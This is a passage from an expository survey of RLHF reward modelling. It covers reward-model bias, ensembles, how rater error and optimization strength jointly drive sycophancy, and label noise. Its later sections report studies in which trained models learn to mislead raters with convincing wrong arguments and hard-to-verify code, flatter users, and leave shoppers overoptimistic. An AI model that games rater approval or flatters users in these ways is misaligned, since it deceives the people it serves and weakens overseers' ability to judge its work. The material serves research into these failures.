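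A cheaper approach reuses the old labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited labels on early answers may not be enough. Suppose raters like up to three phrases of praise and dislike any beyond that, but the reward model can represent only a straight line. The best-fitting line slopes upwards for answers with little praise and downwards for answers with a lot. If the early policy's answers contain little praise, more labels on them only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

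One method refits the reward model after giving more weight to labels whose two answers have become more probable under the current policy. If the policy now produces the endorsing answer three times as often and the correction half as often, a label comparing them gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The reward model then fits best on the kinds of answers the policy currently produces. The method still needs some labels on relevant answers. If none of the labelled toasts contains ten phrases of praise, reweighting them adds no information about how raters would judge one that does.

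In a summarization task, the policy's win rate against reference summaries, measured with a gold model and averaged over three runs, was 62.9% after standard PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. The improvement on a chatbot task was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5% for one of the models tested.

It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the original model. In a single run that separated the two changes, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so the penalty alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The reweighting was also very mild. Because large weights make the fit unstable, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. Ackermann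 and colleagues make a convincing theoretical case that the reward model goes out of date, but their experiments are weaker evidence that reweighting old labels fixes this.

### Comparing reward models with people

Experiments with gold models show what can happen in principle, but to find out whether real reward models depart from human judgment, researchers must compare the two on the same answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used GPT-4o to make 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in the pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it.

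On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and about 15% for structure. The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

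Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time (log-odds of 0.64). When only one contained jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time (log-odds of 0.18). The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in the labels into strong preferences that people do not share.

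Calling this a reward-model error assumes that the people who judged the test pairs represent the people who labelled the training data, which they probably do not. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as human choices, but *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the dataset, lists human labelling for a component with 7,221 of its roughly 80,000 pairs (about 9%). The dataset also includes four collections that language models generated entirely. Newly recruited online workers judged the test pairs, except those for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves.

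The difference matters most for jargon. The reward models preferred the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the new judges. The training labels favoured jargon 54.4% of the time, so the reward models were closer to those labels than to the new judges. Some of the gap between the reward models and the new judges may therefore be a disagreement between two sets of judges, one of which included language models.

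The new judges also disagreed among themselves. Counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, the researchers found agreement of 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people choosing by coin toss would average 75%, though this comparison is rough because the judges could also call a tie. With the judges so divided, a reward model could hardly match their majority votes closely on these two features.

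Other results point to generalization. Length, vagueness and sycophancy each correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with the new judges' choices. If the labels did not favour long or vague answers much more than the new judges did, a difference between judges cannot easily explain why the reward models favoured them. This is the study's best evidence that the reward models introduced some bias beyond what was in the labels. However, natural answers differ in many ways at once, and raters may have rejected some long answers for reasons unrelated to length.

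For sycophancy, the reward models preferred the more agreeable answer less often than people did. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often score an answer higher when it matches a user's wrong suggestion, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies tested different things. The agreeable answers in this study validated the user's opinion and echoed the user's wording, but did not necessarily endorse a false claim. Unlike the reward models, language models acting as judges chose the agreeable answer more often than people did, about 75% to 85% of the time compared with about 50%.

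This study checks four reward models for bias, including the one that Ackermann and colleagues used as their gold standard for the training experiments. If that model overrates jargon, they would have counted a policy that learned to use more jargon as an improvement.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Another way to guard against bad extrapolation is to train several reward models on the same labels and average their scores, or use the lowest. If one model wildly overrates an unfamiliar answer, the others may not. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimizing a policy against one reward model may not raise the policy's score from another model trained on the same data. Since the labels were identical, such a difference must come from how each model generalized.

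Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, with different random seeds, did better than those whose members were only fine-tuned separately. But some exploits still worked because every member made similar errors.

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors specific to each model but not the errors they share. Suppose quality, the shared error and each model's individual error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. If a developer uses a single reward model, quality accounts on average for one third of the amount by which the winning score exceeds the mean. Averaging five models reduces the variance of the individual error to 0.2 and raises quality's share to 45%. Adding more models brings the share closer to 50%, but never above it. Using the lowest score instead of the average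 doesn't remove a shared error either, because that error shifts every model's score equally.

Newer methods are designed to make ensembles use less compute or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including reward models that share most of their network and differ only in their final layers, and methods that average the parameters of separately trained models. The designs that use less compute may lose some of the benefit of an ensemble. If separate pretraining helps because it makes errors less alike, members that share most of a network should share more errors.

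An error shared by all members of a reward-model ensemble could come from the labels they all learned from or from a common way of generalizing. Two pretraining runs with different seeds may still use the same architecture and text, and both may produce models that treat a confident tone as a sign of quality.

Two experiments would help tell these explanations apart. The first would train reward models with different architectures and pretraining data on the same labels. An error that appeared in all of them would more likely come from the labels. The second would keep the reward models and replace the labels with ones free of the error. If the error remained, the labels could not be its source. In experiments with gold models, every label already matches the reference standard, so an error shared by all the proxies must come from generalization.

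The gushing toast would give a confusing result in these experiments. Raters labeled every pair correctly, yet any reward model that extrapolates the effect of praise linearly will overrate a toast with ten phrases of it. The error disappears if the raters are indifferent to praise, or if a reward model whose scores level off after three phrases is trained on the original raters' labels.

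## Why blame cannot be divided between rater error and optimization

The toast with ten phrases of praise went wrong because raters favoured light praise and because the policy went far beyond anything they had compared. A developer would want to know how much of the failure to blame on each, since better labels and weaker optimization cost different amounts. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for how a reward model and optimization together change a policy's behaviour, and the formula shows why this question often has no answer.

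### How the reward gap and β combine

Suppose the starting model endorses the claim about the Moon in 20% of its toasts. The reward model scores every toast with an endorsement ln 1.5, or 0.405 points, above every toast with a correction, which is the gap it would learn if 60% of raters chose the endorsement. Training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(β × 0.405), which equals 1.5^β. At β = 5, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 7.59 = 1.90, so the model endorses the claim in 65.5% of its toasts, an increase of 45.5 percentage points.

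Scores normally vary within each group of answers, and Shapira and colleagues prove a result that allows for this. For any prompt,

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's claim and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers. The covariance, also taken over those answers, is positive if endorsing answers tend to have the larger weights. Since A has only two values, the formula becomes

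change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of answers that endorse the claim before training, m₁ is the average weight of the endorsing answers and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. For small β, this is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. Best-of-n follows a similar rule, except that an answer's weight depends on its rank among the starting model's answers instead of its score.

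The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the starting model. It is largest when the model endorses the claim half the time and zero when it always or never does. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that optimization hardly affects a model confident in its own knowledge holds only when optimization is weak. With the same reward gap, a model that initially endorses the claim 1% of the time does so 7% of the time at β = 5 and 97% at β = 20.

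### Where the reward gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to connect the reward gap to the labels. A mixed pair has one answer that endorses the user's claim and one that corrects it. The statistic is the log-odds that raters choose the endorsement, averaged over the mixed pairs that the starting model would produce. With unlimited labels and a reward model that can reproduce every choice rate, this average equals the reward gap.

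The average log-odds can be negative even if raters usually choose the endorsement. Suppose they choose nine out of ten endorsing toasts 60% of the time. The tenth also gets the bride's name wrong, and they choose it only 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model scores endorsements slightly lower on average, so weak optimization makes them less frequent.

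If no single set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, the statistic and the gap may differ in sign. In one constructed example with four answers, the statistic is 0.316 in favour of agreement, while the best-fitting reward model has a gap of 0.066 against it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the signs match if the statistic is large compared with the reward model's average error in predicting choices. For example, if all actual and predicted choice rates lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap as long as the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

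Shapira and colleagues call a positive statistic a bias, but it covers both preference and error. They suggest that if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person certainly holds the belief in question. They conjecture that training on these labels produces more sycophantic models than training on labels from independent raters, but they have not tested this.

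### Why the shares add up to 200%

Suppose well-informed raters would be indifferent between the two toasts, so that the whole gap of 0.405 comes from rater error. If the developer corrects the errors, the gap disappears and agreement stays at 20% however much the developer optimizes. If the developer keeps the errors but doesn't optimize, agreement also stays at 20%. Rater error and optimization therefore each account for the whole 45.5-point increase, so their shares add up to 200%.

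Adding the starting model to the list makes it 300%. If it never endorsed the claim, there would be nothing for training to amplify.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, is a standard way to make the shares add up to 100%. It introduces the causes in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Whether rater error or optimization is introduced first, the first cause adds nothing and the second adds 45.5 points. Each therefore adds 22.75 points on average, half of the total.

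This equal split is a convention, and it would be the same if the reward gap were huge and optimization very weak. The split also depends on what counts as the absence of a cause. If the developer would never train below β = 1, it makes sense to compare β = 5 with β = 1 instead of zero. Agreement at β = 1 is 27.3% with the errors and 20% without them, so the Shapley shares become 58% for rater error and 42% for optimization, even though the labels and the trained model are the same.

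The biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), while discussing attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each person built by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

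Lewontin also pointed out that shares of variation describe a particular population. If a laboratory trains every model at β = 5 but hires different raters for each one, its models differ in sycophancy only because of their raters, so an analysis of variance attributes 100% of the variation to raters. The same analysis would attribute 100% to optimization at a laboratory that used the same labels for every model and varied β. Both results are correct, but neither divides the 45.5 points in a single model between raters and optimization.

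In 2014, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a different approach that gives interaction its own terms. When a cause works partly through an intermediate variable, his four-way decomposition divides its total effect into parts due to interaction alone, mediation alone, both together, and neither.

Rater error could affect β if developers keep training for as long as raters prefer the newer answers. Suppose they would stop at β = 1 with accurate raters but continue to β = 5 with mistaken ones. The errors add nothing without optimization, but they add 7.3 points through interaction alone when combined with the optimization that would have happened anyway. The extra optimization also adds nothing without the errors, but adds 38.2 points when combined with them. The four parts sum to 45.5 points, most of which are due to both interaction and mediation. This breakdown is more informative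 than an equal split, but the developer still can't tell from it whom to blame.

### The unknown preference changes the shares too

The discussion so far assumes that well-informed raters are indifferent. Comparison labels can't confirm this, because they show only the combined effect of rater preference and rater error. The table shows three combinations of the two that produce the same labels, the same reward gap and the same rise to 65.5% at β = 5, measured from β = 0.

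| Lead that raters want for the endorsement | Lead that error adds | Agreement at β = 5 without the error | Reduction from removing the error | Shapley share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 0 | 65.5% | 0 points | 0% |
| 0 | 0.405 | 20% | 45.5 points | 50% |
| −0.405 | 0.811 | 3.2% | 62.3 points | 68% |

If raters really want corrections, removing their errors lowers agreement with the false claim by more than training raised it. This is because optimization at β = 5 raises agreement by 45.5 points with the errors, but without them it spreads the correction instead and lowers agreement by 16.8 points.

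Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, he treats RLHF as the same kind of exponential reweighting. He argues that it improves welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people want, but can amplify any mismatch between the learned reward and true quality.

### When stronger optimization reverses the direction

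Shapira and colleagues write that optimization can amplify biases but not create them, so the biases must come from the learned reward. Blame could then be divided by role, with the labels determining whether agreement rises or falls and β determining only by how much.

This is correct if all endorsements have one score and all corrections another. It fails when scores vary within the groups, because strong optimization depends mostly on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show this with an example in which a few corrections score extremely well, so that optimization first increases agreement and then reduces it. The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 99% of endorsements score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Corrections lead by 0.95 points on average. If 20% of the starting model's answers endorse the claim, agreement changes as follows:

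- at β = 0.5, it falls to 14%
- at β = 1, it is 19%
- at β = 2, it reaches 88%

A developer who tested the model at β = 0.5 would conclude that the labels favoured accuracy and training worked, but the same reward model produces a severe failure at β = 2. The reward model could have learned the rare high scores from mistaken labels or produced them by extrapolation, and the formula is the same either way.

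The necessary correction also depends on β. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the policy that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false claim. The penalty is ln(m₁/m₀)/β if that is positive and zero otherwise. In the original example, it is 0.405 points at any β. In the example with rare high scores, it is zero at β = 1 and 1.70 points at β = 2. A developer therefore can't measure the reward model's bias once and then choose β separately.

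Shapira and colleagues have not tested this penalty in training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also only keeps agreement at its original level, so a model that endorses the claim 20% of the time before training will still do so afterward.

### Testing whether the gap predicts behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested how common reward gaps are, using factual questions to which a user adds a wrong suggestion or a challenge. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

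On most prompts, the reward models gave the correction the higher average score. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's previous answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers next applied best-of-n to ordinary answers from a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and decreased on the prompts where it favoured correction. The setup partly guarantees this result, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The result could still have been different, because the gap was measured on answers that other models had written under explicit instructions, and best-of-n depends on the highest scores rather than the average.

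Style may explain some of the gap, since an instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more confident answers, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Also, not every prompt contains a false claim. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

A single figure for the contribution of optimization would also be misleading, because the opposite effects on the two groups of prompts partly cancel out. Suppose agreement rises from 20% to 65.5% on a third of prompts and falls from 20% to 3.2% on the rest. The overall rate is then 24%, so optimization appears to have added only four points, even though it changed behaviour greatly in both groups.

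Shapira and colleagues also compared a public PPO-trained model with the model it started from and found the trained one more sycophantic. This agrees with their account, but they did not train the model themselves, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward gap from everything else that training changed.

Their theory assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They suggest that sycophancy is a feature of the raters' preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, but assuming unlimited labels rules out reward-model failures caused by too little data. They acknowledge that limited data and imperfect training could interact with overoptimization and alter the predicted effects.

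### How random errors become errors that optimization finds

Random rater mistakes shrink the differences between reward-model scores but don't reverse them if labels are unlimited. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a system to simulate human raters and found that such mistakes can cause overoptimization when labels are limited.

AlpacaFarm had language models choose between pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions. When GPT-4 made all the choices using a single prompt, the policy's win rate kept rising with harder optimization. When people made the choices, it rose and then fell. To reproduce the decline, AlpacaFarm used 13 simulated raters, based on different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random by replacing half of them with coin tosses.

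They then used best-of-n to test label flipping and the number of simulated raters separately. Label flipping accounted for most of the overoptimization. Without it, the win rate kept rising with n, whether there was one rater or 13. When labels were flipped, overoptimization appeared even with one rater and was strongest with 13. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that induced overoptimization.

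In this experiment too, the effects of error and optimization depend on each other. At n = 1 there is only one answer to choose, so the reward model has no influence and flipped labels do no harm. At large n, accurate labels led to better answers and flipped labels eventually led to worse ones.

Flipping some labels has partly the same effect as having fewer labels. A flip rate of 25% halves the gap between each choice rate and 50%, so 60% becomes 55%. When raters are nearly evenly split on a pair, measuring the smaller gap equally well takes about four times as many labels. By this rough calculation, 10,000 labels are about as informative as 4,200 accurate ones at a flip rate of 17.5%, 2,500 at 25% and 900 at 35%. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer labels were easier to overoptimize, which is consistent with flipped labels having the same effect.

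Selection can turn rater errors that balance out overall into a bias towards one phrase. Suppose 1,000 stock phrases, such as "what a lovely fact", have no effect on raters' considered judgments. Each phrase appears in just one of the two answers in 100 comparisons, and raters click the wrong answer in 25 of these. About half the wrong clicks go to the answer with the phrase, so the errors balance out across all the phrases. But for the phrase that benefits most from chance, typically about 20 of the 25 wrong clicks go to the answer containing it. A reward model fitted to these labels may learn that this phrase improves an answer.

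Suppose random rater errors cause a reward model to overrate a particular phrase, even though nobody wanted the phrase and no rater had a consistent bias towards it. A weakly optimized policy will rarely use it, and other phrases will be underrated just as often as overrated. A strongly optimized policy will use the phrase constantly, because optimization favors high scores. Since this failure results from both the random errors and the optimization, it seems arbitrary to classify it as rater error rather than overoptimization, or the reverse.

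The damage also showed up when Dubois and colleagues asked human judges to compare the resulting models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. A model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the 44% it won before this training. Training on the single GPT-4 rater's labels raised the win rate to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%. The noisy labels also came from a more varied group of simulated raters, so label flipping may not explain the whole difference.

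These results do not show that random errors matter more than systematic ones, because the simulation used the same 13 raters, without the flips, to judge the final answers. If those raters all favoured something undesirable, the policy's win rate would rise as it learned to produce it. The simulated raters chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people, and selecting the best of 16 answers roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. Longer answers could be an improvement or a failure, depending on the reference standard, but the experiment could score them only as an improvement.

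Overoptimization can also occur without noisy labels. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 30,000 pairs labelled by a gold model, so the labels were correct by definition. Standard PPO, without a KL penalty, still led to overoptimization. The researchers paired each of the policy's answers with one from the starting model, then sorted the pairs by whether the policy's answer contained any token (a word or piece of a word) that was very unlikely to occur at that point in the text in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the policy's answer contained no such token, but on only 58.1% when it did.

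The two studies are compatible. Dubois and colleagues selected the best of at most 1,024 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 5.9, and PPO without a penalty can reach a much higher divergence. Accurate labels may have postponed the decline beyond the range the study tested. Label noise may therefore cause most overoptimization at some optimization strengths but not at others.

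Separate stages of training can have effects that depend on each other, even though a developer can collect better labels without changing the training algorithm. Dai and colleagues are right that a reward model's failure to capture preferences occurs at a different stage, but they treat it as a parallel problem.

### When an approximate division is reasonable

With weak optimization, a developer can divide a change in behaviour between rater preference and rater error. In the last row of the table, raters prefer the correction by 0.405 points, but error adds 0.811 points to the endorsement. At β = 0.1, agreement rises by about 0.65 percentage points: preference alone would lower it by about 0.65, and error adds about 1.3. At β = 5, the separate effects no longer add up to the total change. Preference alone would lower agreement by 16.8 percentage points and error alone would raise it by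 73.5, which sums to a rise of 56.7, but the actual rise is 45.5.

Measuring agreement in log-odds solves this problem if all endorsements have one score and all corrections another. The change in log-odds is then β times the gap between the two scores, so the contributions of preference and error add up at any β. The developer still needs evidence other than labels to find out how large each contribution is. Blame cannot be divided between rater error and β either when optimization is weak or when agreement is measured in log-odds, because error and β are multiplied together in both cases.

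The effects of small changes to an existing system are nearly additive. In the original example, raising β by 10% from 5 would increase agreement by 4.4 points, and so would raising the reward gap by 10%. Raising both would increase it by 8.9 points, almost exactly the sum. A developer choosing between slightly better labels and slightly gentler training can use such figures to compare what each would achieve for its cost, but can't add them up to explain how the model got from 20% to 65.5%.

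It is also reasonable to attribute a change to one factor if the other is fixed. If a product team has settled on β = 5, correcting the rater errors in the original example will reduce agreement by 45.5 points, compared with 7.3 points if it has settled on β = 1. Either figure is a definite answer as long as the team reports β with it.

Developers can also try to hold the amount of extrapolation constant. Dai and colleagues changed PPO so that it gives the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data does not support. In their experiments, the gold score kept rising throughout training. With human labels, a failure that persisted under this restriction would be more likely to come from the labels than from unfamiliar answers. But the restriction checks one token at a time, so a toast with ten phrases of praise could pass if each phrase plausibly continued the text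 before it.

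## How optimized answers change the raters' errors and preferences

The calculations so far used a fixed rater error, such as 0.405 points, and showed its effect under optimization. In practice, how often raters err depends on the answers they see, and optimization changes those answers.

### The same raters with a higher error rate

Suppose a policy endorses the claim about the Moon, and nine out of ten of its endorsements are crude. Raters choose a crude endorsement over a correction only 20% of the time. The tenth is persuasive, perhaps because it quotes an invented astronaut, and raters choose it 70% of the time. Overall, raters wrongly choose this policy's endorsements over corrections 25% of the time.

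A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the persuasive endorsements 2.23 points above the crude ones. Training at β = 1 makes about half of all endorsements persuasive and raises the raters' error rate to 45%. At β = 2, the error rate is 65%. Any given answer still fools the same share of raters, but the policy produces more of the answers that fool them.

Wen and colleagues reported a rise of this kind in 2024. Besides the programming task described earlier, they trained a model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 raters had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct, and they earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The table shows how often raters approved wrong outputs on questions that the model got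 wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training signal rewarded | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Score from a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Score from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

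Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters were not getting lazier.

The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, so the student raters relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly organized and its errors were easy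 to spot.

A developer who measures the raters' error rate only once, on early outputs, can therefore badly misjudge later ones. Suppose 40% of programs are correct, and raters approve 80% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. They approve 50% overall. If training raises the approval rate for wrong programs to 48% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 61%. A developer who uses the old error rates to estimate accuracy from this figure will conclude that 62% of programs are correct, when the true figure is still 40%.

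Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Their answers became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. Optimization made raters' errors much more common only when the training signal also rewarded convincing wrong answers.

### A failed replication

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how small changes in reward can produce large changes in behaviour, cites this result as a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its argument. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the original question-answering experiments (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

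The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but never the passage, so it could not check whether the argument was true. The policy received only the beginning of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the questions. Such a policy can do little except guess and argue well. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

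They then repeated the training with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, but supplied the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they removed the full passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain most of the difference in accuracy, but do not fully explain why the original policy got slightly worse.

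*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned either choice. The objection seems right, because readers took the experiment as a test of ordinary RLHF, and a developer would normally let a reward model see the text it needs to judge an answer.

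Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and its raters did have the passage. The rise in false approvals is therefore still good evidence that raters' errors depend on the answers they see, but much weaker evidence that standard RLHF produces such answers. For the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They also suspect that a tight limit on program length encouraged dense code, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

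### Rater error, overoptimization or both

Whether the programming result counts as rater error or overoptimization depends on the reference standard. If the standard is the full set of tests, every false approval is a rater error. Strict overoptimization also requires quality to fall, and correctness on this task did not fall. The clearest candidate for strict overoptimization is the question-answering model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. *The Policy Cliff* reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness for this model and a 9.4-point rise in approval.

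If the standard is instead what a competent student concludes after ten minutes, the programs improved, and there was neither rater error nor overoptimization. Few people would choose this standard for software, but developers come close to it when they use time-limited human ratings as their final measure of quality. A third standard is what the same students would conclude with unlimited time. Nobody measured this, so we do not know how many of the false approvals would remain.

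The example with crude and persuasive endorsements shows that both causes can be fully present. Suppose endorsements make up 30% of the starting model's answers. Training at β = 1 reduces their share to 16% because crude endorsements become rare. The share then rises to 20% at β = 2 and 36% at β = 3 as persuasive endorsements spread. The average reward-model score rises throughout. A fact-checker would call everything past β = 1 overoptimization, yet the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly and never extrapolates. As with the summarizer that kept copying sentences, new labels from the same raters would not help.

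### Ratings before and after the outcome

A rater can also provide two different standards by judging the same answer twice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping chatbots that could see every product's real features when the customer could not. Unlike the policy with the shortened passages, these chatbots had the information they needed to be truthful.

A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one version, it did so immediately after the conversation. In the other, it was first shown a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. The researchers reasoned that a chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but that this does not help if the customer sees the outcome before rating.

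The researchers then had 200 people shop with the resulting chatbots. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, but 2.65 once buyers had learned whether their purchase met their requirements. For the chatbot trained on feedback given after the outcome, the ratings were 3.69 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with feedback after the outcome.

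A language model supplied the training labels, so the experiment does not show that real customers' labels would have had the same effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another marketplace test, where RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction and made several kinds of misleading language more common.

The falling ratings are fairly easy to interpret as corrected errors, because the researchers gave each shopper a requirement at the start and the outcome showed whether the product met it. Advice about personal matters is harder to judge, because it can change what the person wants.

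### When agreement changes the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested this in two experiments on conflicts between people. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict in which Reddit users had agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either affirmed the narrator's actions or sided with the Reddit users, and rated the situation from the narrator's perspective. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant.

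Participants who received sycophantic answers rated the narrator, or themselves, as more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. In both experiments, they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

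In the first experiment, the extra confidence is an error if we take the Reddit verdict as the standard. The participants' own conflicts had no such verdict, and the researchers knew only one side of them. Willingness to apologize also depends partly on what someone wants, so a lower score may reflect a changed preference instead of a mistake. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation and did not check later whether anyone apologized.

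Their comparison also makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from agreement. In the first experiment, the alternative answer told people that the narrator was wrong, which may have moved them in the opposite direction. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that agreement alone may have a smaller effect.

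Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants briefly discuss a personal situation with each of three unlabelled assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other assistants to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice.

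This looks like a real preference, because participants had tried the alternatives and it is reasonable to want to feel understood. But they chose after only three exchanges with each assistant, so they could not consider longer-term effects.

To measure such effects, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to an AI. On a seven-point scale, this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70).

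These effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no measurable difference in how much time people spent with others. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to how participants compared the people in their lives with the assistant. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by those people than by the assistant, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Some participants may therefore have started to judge their friends by a standard the assistant had helped set.

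### Preferences before, during and after

If an assistant can change what people want, "what the user prefers" must specify when. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this by making the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The same answer can then have different values at different points in the interaction.

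In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now values each round of this content at −100. Once he believes the theories, he would value each round at +100, including the rounds he has already seen. Three rounds in a row are worth:

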